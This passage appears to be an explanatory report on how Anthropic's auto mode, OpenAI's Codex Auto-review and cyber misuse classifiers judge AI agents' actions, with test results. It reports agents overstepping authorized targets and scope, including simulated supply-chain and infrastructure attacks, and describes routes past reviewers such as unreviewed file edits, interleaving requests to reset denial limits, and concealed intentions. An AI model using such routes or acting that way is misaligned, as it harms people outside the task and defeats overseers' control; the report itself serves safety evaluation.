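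### Planted attacks and injected instructions

Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests with deliberate attacks, and neither included human reviewers. The first was a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context about the repository. Apollo then tested the classifier again with a set of attacks that Anthropic had never received.

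On this held-out set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This pooled figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the fixes. If the miss rate on the held-out set had started at 12%, the new rate would be about 7.8% (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, but Anthropic did not report whether the stricter classifier also blocked more harmless calls. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that the 7% does not describe ordinary use.

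For the second test, on prompt injection, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encounters hidden instructions that could lead to harms such as data theft or financial fraud. It ran each scenario ten times per model. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, assuming each model faced all 720 attempts.

| | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
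|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but only about two had succeeded with all checks off. Even those two can't be credited to the classifier, because auto mode also includes the probe that scans incoming text and warns the agent. The test therefore shows that these Claude models resist this set of injections, but it barely measures the classifier's effect. Many more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, and the reviewer reduced that number by about 69%.

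None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded, but these were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. Runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so for estimating how auto mode would handle a new kind of attack, the sample size is closer to 72. With no successes in 72 independent scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4% at 95% confidence.

Comparing the two companies is even harder. Trajectory Labs used its own browser integration for both agents, which left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The OpenAI models did worse on browser tasks. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

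Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts any version of auto mode could protect against a project whose instructions tell the agent to install and run a harmful helper package before the tests, because the command looks routine and the harmful code is inside the package.

### Tasks with unclear authorization

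Academic researchers have since tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement, on tasks chosen to be difficult. Some tasks are difficult because the request doesn't state its limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of harmless tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios without a declaration of consent and in none of the same scenarios with one. The 17.1% figure measures the agent's behaviour and is unrelated to the classifier's 17% miss rate, but it indicates that a classifier has the most actions to block when requests are vague.

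In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from 128 such requests, covering four tasks: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many targets they could cover and how much is at stake. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment that also has other people's jobs and jobs for neighbouring tickets. For each prompt, a fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorized.

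The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 affected targets outside the authorized set.

| | Unsafe actions | Of these, allowed | Safe actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

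The classifier never received 51 of the 142 unsafe actions (36%) because auto mode exempts edits to files inside the project folder. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the record directly. In one case described by Ji and colleagues, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a job that the request did not cover, but an edit that removed the same job from the record went through. They do not regard this as evasion, since the agent was just using the tool available to it.

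How much this gap matters depends on the project. On a real cluster, deleting a line from a local file would not normally cancel anything. But some teams keep the configuration of live systems in their project folders, where an edit can take effect as soon as another program reads the file. Anthropic relies on later review through version control, which may come too late in those cases.

However, the exemption accounts for fewer than half of the misses. The classifier examined 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64. Anthropic uses the branch job as an example of what auto mode would block. The agent did that job entirely with git commands, all of which reached the classifier, but the classifier allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe deletions. It seems to have responded more to the size and setting of an action than to whether the user had authorized that target. It was more likely to stop a command with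 many targets than one that named a single wrong branch, though the mix of jobs explains part of that difference. In high-stakes settings such as production servers, it caught somewhat more of the unsafe actions, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

This pattern arises because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, such as the answer when the agent looks up who owns a job. The overall benefit was therefore small. With auto mode on, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 without any checks.

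Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. They also used one agent model, simulated tools and the April 2026 version of auto mode. An AI model judged each action, and a human who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's instructions to require that the user name the specific target, which addresses the weakness the test exposed, but nobody has repeated the test.

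The test had no human reviewers either, so it does not contradict the tester study, but it does show a kind of case where a person might do better. The user who wrote "my stale job" knows which job is hers, and would probably notice an unfamiliar name in an approval prompt if she read it. In the tester study, neither the human testers nor auto mode had that advantage.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second independent test, covered harm that the text of a command does not reveal, as in Willison's example. In 102 tasks, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a deployment, and the project's own tool also deleted or overwrote a protected file. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent model with no approval step. The difference is nine tasks and could be chance. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in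 harm with auto mode and 19.7% without an approval step, but the agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode (44.0% compared with 57.4%).

These figures are only a rough guide to the product, because the researchers ran Claude Code with Anthropic's rules but used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The runs without approval also used different software, which may explain some of the difference. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the same models but replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges the command's effects. Harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Missing information was therefore the classifier's main limitation on these tasks, and a person who reads only the command would lack the same information.

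### Extension to other Claude apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Seven months earlier, it had been a research preview for Team customers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that the published data are specific to Claude Code. The closest independent evidence for other kinds of work is probably the study by Sharma and colleagues, which used tasks involving banking, travel and office software.

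## How Codex Auto-review judges actions that leave the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands inside an enforced sandbox, and its classifier, Auto-review, examines only the agent's requests to go beyond it. Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, examines most of the shell commands an agent proposes. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. About a week later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explained the design and published test results in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

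Until then, a Codex user could either approve each such request by hand or switch to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI describe habits much like those Anthropic found among its own users. Some people switch to Full Access out of frustration. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority had a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything an agent might do. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

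Auto-review is still optional. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), it now appears as "Approve for me" in the permissions menu, and desktop app users have to enable it in the settings before they can select it. OpenAI recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks.

### What the sandbox enforces

The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits whatever command the agent writes. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that a command starts, such as git or a test runner, inherit the same limits. Disguising a command can defeat a text filter but not the sandbox, because the operating system checks which file the command tries to change.

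OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for a project under version control. The agent can read files, run routine commands, and write to the project folder and temporary folders, but its commands have no network access. The project's .git folder, which holds the version history, is read-only.

Under these defaults, the agent needs approval to delete a branch on the developer's own machine, because that changes the .git folder, and to delete one from the shared server, because that uses the network. If it tries without asking, the command fails. If the safeguard were instead a classifier that had to spot every dangerous command, any command it missed would run.

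### What triggers a review

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to the reviewer: shell commands that need wider permissions, network requests that the sandbox has blocked, edits outside the permitted folders, visits by the agent's browser to a new website, and certain calls to external tools. All of these would otherwise wait for a person's approval. Requests to operate another application on the user's computer still go to the user. If the user has told Codex never to ask for approval, there are no requests to review.

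External tools are a weak point because the Codex sandbox does not contain them. The user's settings and the labels attached by the tool's provider determine whether a call needs approval. A call to a tool labeled as destructive always needs it. If a provider leaves that label off a tool that deletes records, and the user has not set a stricter rule, the call could run without review.

Users and companies can also write rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox without approval, so the reviewer doesn't check them. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex internally and gives examples of rules narrow enough to be fairly safe. One lets the agent view and list pull requests but not merge them. Another lets it inspect a computing cluster but not change it.

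### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer is a Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether one proposed action should run. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate agent for this because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a boundary as another obstacle.

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. Codex leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

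Auto mode hides tool results and the agent's prose from its classifier. The main difference in Codex Auto-review is that the reviewer can find out where something came from. If the agent looks up a job's owner before trying to cancel the job, the reviewer can read the owner's name. If the agent tries to upload a file because a web page contained an instruction to do so, the reviewer can read the page and recognize that the instruction did not come from the user.

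The disadvantage is that a planted instruction can reach the reviewer as well as the agent, and the agent's updates may make a bad action look acceptable. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse with this extra text. Trębacz and colleagues do not report a similar comparison, so it is unclear whether the extra text helps the Codex reviewer more than it hurts.

### How the reviewer decides

The reviewer weighs how risky the action is against how clearly the user authorized it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorization from the user and must not match a deny rule. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions even if the user asked for them. The policy mainly guards against sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destruction that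 is hard to reverse.

OpenAI publishes the default policy, and companies can replace the part that describes their own environment. Individual users can write a local policy too, but the company's version takes precedence. If the review fails because of an error or a garbled verdict, the action does not run. A timeout also stops the action, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not mean the action is unsafe.

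In April, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so the choice was a compromise, presumably to save time and money. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a blog post about configuring Codex, reports that OpenAI deprecated GPT-5.4 at the end of August for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account. The reviewer may therefore run on a newer model now, in which case the April test results would no longer apply.

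### After a denial

When the reviewer denies a request, Codex sends the agent the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same outcome through a workaround or indirect means. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026. Both counts cover a single turn, from the user's request to the agent's final message. If denials occurred at random, at the rate of about 1% that OpenAI reports, the chance of three in a row would be about one in a million. When it happens, the agent is probably repeatedly requesting something it should not have, or the reviewer is repeatedly misjudging a legitimate task.

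Anything other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent could avoid the three-in-a-row limit by mixing harmless requests with ones likely to be denied. The limit of ten denials in 50 reviews is meant to catch longer patterns like this, but it still allows nine denials in any 50 reviews. Auto mode has similar limits of three denials in a row or 20 in total. When an interactive session reaches either limit, auto mode returns it to manual approval, whereas Codex ends the turn.

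A user who disagrees with a denial can type "/approve", pick the action from a list of recent denials and allow one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer with a note that the user approved it. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. If a user approves a dangerous command out of habit, the reviewer therefore checks it again, which does not happen with manual approval.

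### The snapshot of 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of this arrangement with a snapshot from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 | 92.8% |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 | 7.13% |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer route | 4 | 0.04% |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 | 0.03% |

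Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, while Auto-review did so for three. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's summary of "roughly 200x".

In this snapshot, about 93% of the agent's actions run without review, so the user depends on the sandbox for those. Trębacz and colleagues point out that this share varies with the type of work and the sandbox settings.

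A small number of reviews can therefore mean that the sandbox is too permissive. If a user gives commands in the project folder unrestricted network access, the agent will interrupt less often, but it can also upload a customer database without crossing a boundary that triggers a review. OpenAI recommends narrower changes, such as adding one neighbouring folder or allowing one test command. On its own employees' machines, OpenAI requires the sandbox, blocks some websites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

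Reviews also cost money because each one calls another model. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models they had chosen. The report is unverified, but it may be consistent with the snapshot. At the snapshot's rate, a job with 100 actions would trigger about seven reviews. If the usage dashboard counts the job as one turn and each review as another, the reviewer would account for most of the turns shown, even though it examined only 7% of the actions.

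### Why the approval rate is not a false-positive rate

To test how often Auto-review blocks requests that users would approve, Trębacz and colleagues used a sample of requests from March 2026 that OpenAI employees had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. It may have been right to block some of the other 0.9%, because an employee's approval doesn't guarantee that a request was harmless.

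Calculating the false-positive rate requires knowing which requests were harmless, and an employee's approval is weak evidence of that. Some of the denials may have been correct, and some of the approvals may have been mistakes.

The table below shows how much this matters, assuming 10,000 requests, a 99.1% approval rate, and a reviewer that catches 90% of dangerous requests. The number of dangerous requests is hypothetical.

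| Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests denied | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.90% |
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The approval rate would be the same with 90 needless denials or with none. It does limit the false-positive rate, which cannot be much above 0.9% if dangerous requests are rare. But it doesn't measure safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

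OpenAI also reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions, including the 9,280 in every 10,000 that never reached the reviewer, so this rate measures how smoothly the whole system runs. To estimate the reviewer's false-positive rate, OpenAI would have to label a sample of the requests, including denied ones, independently of the employee's and the reviewer's decisions.

### Recall on synthetic cases

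OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions for a useful safety test, so Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of those showing overeagerness, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.

Auto-review's recall of about 90% is higher than the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode caught in Anthropic's March test, but this does not show that Auto-review is better. Anthropic used real actions, while Auto-review was tested on synthetic cases, which may contain fewer of the remarks that auto mode's classifier wrongly classified as consent. Trębacz and colleagues also do not give the number of cases. The 95% confidence interval for a recall of about 90% would run from roughly 83% to 95% with 100 cases, and from 88% to 92% with 1,000.

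The headline recall for prompt injection, 99.3%, covers only attacks that try to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall falls to 90.2% across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, according to a footnote. If those two were the only categories left out of the headline figure, and all five had the same number of attacks, the reviewer would have caught about 77% of the deletions and tampering.

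Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That is a reasonable defense if the attacks deleted scratch files, but the user had not asked for any of these actions, and an agent that obeys an injected instruction to delete something trivial may obey the next one too. The 90.2% figure better measures how often the reviewer stops an injected instruction, and the 99.3% figure how often it stops the attacks OpenAI considers most dangerous.

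Auto-review also scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, which tests whole sequences of actions. A sequence counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. This is easier than stopping the harmful action itself, because needlessly rejecting an earlier action would also count.

None of these figures accounts for an agent that tries again. If the reviewer had an independent 90.3% chance of denying each overeager attempt, at least one of nine attempts would get through about 60% of the time. As with auto mode, the true figure is probably lower.

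### Misled reviewers and unreviewed harm

OpenAI tells users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. It had people and automated systems attack the reviewer to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and some attacks misled the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved. Trębacz and colleagues do not describe the attack methods or say how often they worked. They are fixing the cases they found but do not expect a system of this type ever to offer firm guarantees.

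The test by Trajectory Labs supports this caution, since adding the reviewer to Codex reduced successful injections by only about 69%. This is far below the 99.3% from Trębacz and colleagues, who counted how often the reviewer denied the cases it received. Trajectory Labs instead counted attacks that succeeded against the whole agent, which could include harmful actions that never triggered a review.

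An agent can do harm without leaving the sandbox. It can overwrite uncommitted work, or add a flaw to the source code that takes effect when the code ships. It can also write a script inside the project without review, then ask to run it outside the sandbox. The reviewer could open the script before deciding, but it rarely makes such checks. If the shortened transcript leaves out the script's contents, this may look like a routine request to run a project file.

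For the same reason, Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless, or do damage where its actions aren't reviewed. They recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including of the model's chain of thought. Chain-of-thought monitoring also has limits, and in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September 2026, OpenAI stressed the need for auditing methods that go beyond it.

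Auto-review suits hacking work especially badly, because a security tester needs network access to the client's systems. Once the sandbox permits those connections, the attacks no longer cross a boundary that would trigger a review. OpenAI therefore gives stricter advice to developers who build their own agents for such work. Its *Cybersecurity checks* tells them to check each proposed call against the approved scope, block calls when the review is unavailable, and keep separate limits on files and network access. Developers have to build these checks themselves, because OpenAI's approval to use a cyber model covers access to the model and does not configure the tools or the scope of the job.

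## Classifiers that stop users from misusing a model for hacking

Auto mode and Auto-review both base their decisions on what the user has authorized, so they offer much less protection when the user is the attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI address this case with cyber misuse classifiers, which block prohibited hacking even if the user explicitly asked for it.

These classifiers run on the companies' servers and read the text that goes into the model and comes out of it. Tool calls are part of that output, so the classifiers cover actions as well as answers. The harness on the user's machine can run only the calls it receives from the server, so a call that the server withholds or cuts off partway never runs. An ordinary user can't turn this check off in the settings or avoid it by writing a different harness. But the check can't undo commands that the agent ran earlier in the session.

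### What Anthropic's classifiers block

Anthropic runs classifiers on the inputs and outputs of all its generally released models. It trains the ones for Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of cyber activity. Two are "dual use", meaning that both attackers and defenders do this kind of work.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware; denial of service; hiding an intrusion from security software | Block |
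| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses); password attacks; writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

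Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software, for example, but it blocks help with this because attackers would gain far more from it than defenders. High-risk work is legitimate if the target's owner has authorized it, but the classifier usually can't determine from the text whether they have, so Fable 5 blocks all high-risk work by default.

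The boundary between the two dual-use categories moves over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and to allow it to find the rest so that defenders can fix them. As other models improve, more vulnerabilities fall into the allowed category, and a classifier trained on last year's boundary will block work that no longer gives an attacker any advantage.

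Anthropic also blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow, which it calls a "safety margin." A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which produces more false positives but lets fewer dangerous requests past. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its description of these safeguards gives no recall or false-positive rate, and the most specific quantity it gives is "a large fraction" of low-risk requests.

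The margin seems to include some ordinary defensive work. Anthropic lists taking malware apart as benign, but warns users of its generally available models that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. It advises professionals whose work the classifiers block to apply for special access. Everyone can still use the models to review code for security and search their own source code for vulnerabilities.

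### What the user experiences

When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal and usually tries something else. A block by the misuse classifier is more disruptive. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces the error message he received in Claude Code. It said that his request had triggered restrictions on cyber content, and that he could edit his last message, start a new session or switch to an older model. It also linked to an application form for security professionals, and Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days after he applied.

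A flag can also affect later messages. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, security researchers complained that Claude rejected even simple follow-up messages if something earlier in the conversation looked like a violation, so they had to start over. This probably happens because the classifier receives the earlier conversation along with each new message. The context helps it recognize an attack spread over several messages, but a researcher can lose hours of an agent's work to a single false alarm.

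Similarly, when GPT-5.6 Sol blocks a request, OpenAI lets the user retry it on a less capable model in ChatGPT or Codex. This makes sense if the danger comes from capabilities that only the strongest model has.

### How OpenAI's classifiers work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system with two tiers. The first is a set of fast classifiers that determine only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If any of them flags the conversation, the second tier, a slower model, reasons about the response, matches it to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. As in auto mode's two stages, the first tier can flag too much because the second makes the decision.

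GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller sibling Terra also have activation classifiers, which are probes that check the model's internal activations for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. When a probe finds such signs, the server stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the danger, the server blocks the response. Otherwise, the text resumes. A false alarm from the probe therefore causes only a short delay, as long as the second check correctly identifies the content as harmless.

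Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, does not use activation classifiers. OpenAI does not give a separate error rate for these classifiers, so their contribution is hard to judge. OpenAI also uses probes to monitor the agents its own staff use, and says these probes run on every token the model generates.

OpenAI's restrictions differ somewhat from Anthropic's. OpenAI lets a person use the model to look for vulnerabilities in code, but restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents and attacks that chain several exploits. The scale of an operation is hard to determine from a single response, so OpenAI also reviews accounts for patterns across many requests.

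OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same misuse classifiers for its newer flagship, along with a separate monitor for misalignment. This monitor checks the agent's chain of thought and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the monitor covers all of Astra's tool use outside the company, at "significant compute cost". But the monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each call, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

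### What the published recall figures mean

OpenAI tested the two-tier system for GPT-5.6 on a deliberately difficult set of examples. Some were borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, some came from its investigations team, and some were synthetic. Subject experts and OpenAI employees validated the examples. The table shows the share that the system flagged.

| | Prompt | Response | Overall |
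|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |

The system missed about one in five of the cyber cases. OpenAI chose hard cases, so this figure doesn't show what share of real attacks would get through. OpenAI does not give the number of examples, so the figure's uncertainty is unknown.

The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it can't be their average. It presumably counts a case as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the response. If so, checking the prompt as well as the response adds very little in cybersecurity, raising recall from 79.8% to 80.6%. If the two checks made independent errors, together they would have caught about 95% of the cases. Apparently, requests that look innocent tend to produce responses that also look innocent, as one would expect when attackers and defenders run the same commands.

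OpenAI responds to such misses by arguing that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at each one. But a classifier's errors at those steps are unlikely to be independent, because a story that makes the first step look like authorized testing will probably make the later ones look that way too. An attack with five detectable steps would therefore probably escape notice more often than independent errors would imply, which is less than once in 3,000 attempts if the classifier has an 80.6% chance of catching each step.

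A fixed test set also does not include people who adapt to the classifier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found ways past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing that OpenAI reported at launch, often within hours. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more. For Astra, four private testing firms found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

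OpenAI's safeguards section for GPT-5.6 gives no false-positive rate alongside the recall. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those on earlier models. This figure measures volume, and a classifier with a lower threshold for blocking could produce the same increase while stopping many more harmless requests. OpenAI admits that the stricter safeguards cause friction for legitimate users.

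OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure refusals by the model itself, not the effect of the classifiers, because OpenAI tested it without its production classifiers.

### The cost to security work

The best published evidence of over-blocking comes from OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, its access level for verified defenders. OpenAI measured how many of the same legitimate security tasks its models completed with the standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue.

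| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue also raised both models' completion rate to 100% on tasks that involve finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. The tests do not separate the classifiers' blocks from the models' own refusals, so they measure how much all the safeguards together hinder defenders.

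OpenAI intends to restrict most of the work lost in these numbers, so they are not false-positive rates in the usual sense. Suppose a company hires a tester to find out whether a flaw in its software is exploitable. With the standard safeguards, Astra will almost never write the exploit she needs to find out. The tester would call this a false positive, but OpenAI would say its policy was applied correctly. A better classifier would not help her, because it would still be working without the information that the company hired her.

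The safeguards also interfere with work that the policy allows. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, or slow and stop agents that run for a long time. It said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

Some researchers doubt that the protection justifies blocking defenders' work. Tim Becker, whose criticism PiunikaWeb reports, argues that real attackers use models they host themselves, where no company can add a classifier. If he is right, the classifiers mainly block defenders. But Anthropic has disrupted hacking operations that used Claude, so at least some attackers use hosted models. Self-hosted models are also somewhat weaker. AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models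 from four to seven months earlier. A classifier on the newest closed model can therefore delay attackers' access to similar abilities by roughly half a year, which gives defenders some time to find and fix vulnerabilities first. The benefit is smaller for older models, whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere.

### Access for verified defenders

To avoid blocking legitimate work, both companies check who the user is and relax the classifiers for those they approve. In July 2026, Anthropic had a single level of special access, which lifted the blocks on high-risk dual-use work but not on prohibited uses, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. The current version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, has three tiers.

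| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 |

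Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

The requirements exclude some legitimate testers. An independent penetration tester can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certifications, and evidence of recent work. By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems, so a firm needs a second approval to test its clients' systems. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer.

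OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, also verifies individuals and organizations, and it continues to monitor approved users. For Astra, OpenAI started with a small group of testers, then extended access through Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, many of which presumably fall outside the program's purpose. Astra also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that look risky.

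An attacker could get around these controls by stealing an approved user's account, which has relaxed safeguards. Both companies require approved users to have stronger login security. Anthropic also requires most of them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

Verification establishes who the users are, but not whether they may attack a particular target. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies on the teams' word. An approved tester's agent can also reach a stranger's machine by mistake, and the misuse classifier is less likely to stop it because Anthropic has relaxed the classifier to allow this kind of attack. Such users need a separate check of each call against the scope of the job, like the one OpenAI recommends to developers.

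### Models tested with the classifiers off

Evaluators have to switch off a model's cyber classifiers to find out how well it can hack. Otherwise an attack might fail only because a classifier interrupted it. OpenAI says AISI disabled the classifiers for this reason in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also reduces its safeguards for some early partners who do defensive work. As of August, those with access to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners, used it without any cyber safeguards.

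Switching off the classifiers also removes some protection against the agent itself. A misuse classifier that recognizes malware can stop an agent from uploading it even if no user asked for the upload. AISI reviewed 122 runs of its cyber tests and found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10. All 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and both models were running without their cyber classifiers.

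AISI then tested for this behaviour in a simulation, where the agent could do no real damage. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target later installs. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the simulated victims as people who maintain freely available software.

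OpenAI's own test provides evidence to the contrary. With the models' cyber safeguards off, OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had modelled the test on an earlier incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid that shortcut without becoming equally careful about others. As Socket points out, good behaviour in the tested settings does not establish that Astra will stay within its assigned scope everywhere.

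AISI's simulation is more relevant to evaluators and approved testers, who give Astra offensive work under weaker restrictions, than to ordinary customers, who use it with the classifiers on and would rarely set it a hacking task. It does not show how often Astra would attack outsiders while working for ordinary customers, or how many of the simulated attacks the classifiers would have stopped. Anthropic has since examined the second question for its own classifiers, using transcripts of real break-ins by Claude models.

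## Four break-ins by Claude models, replayed through four kinds of monitor

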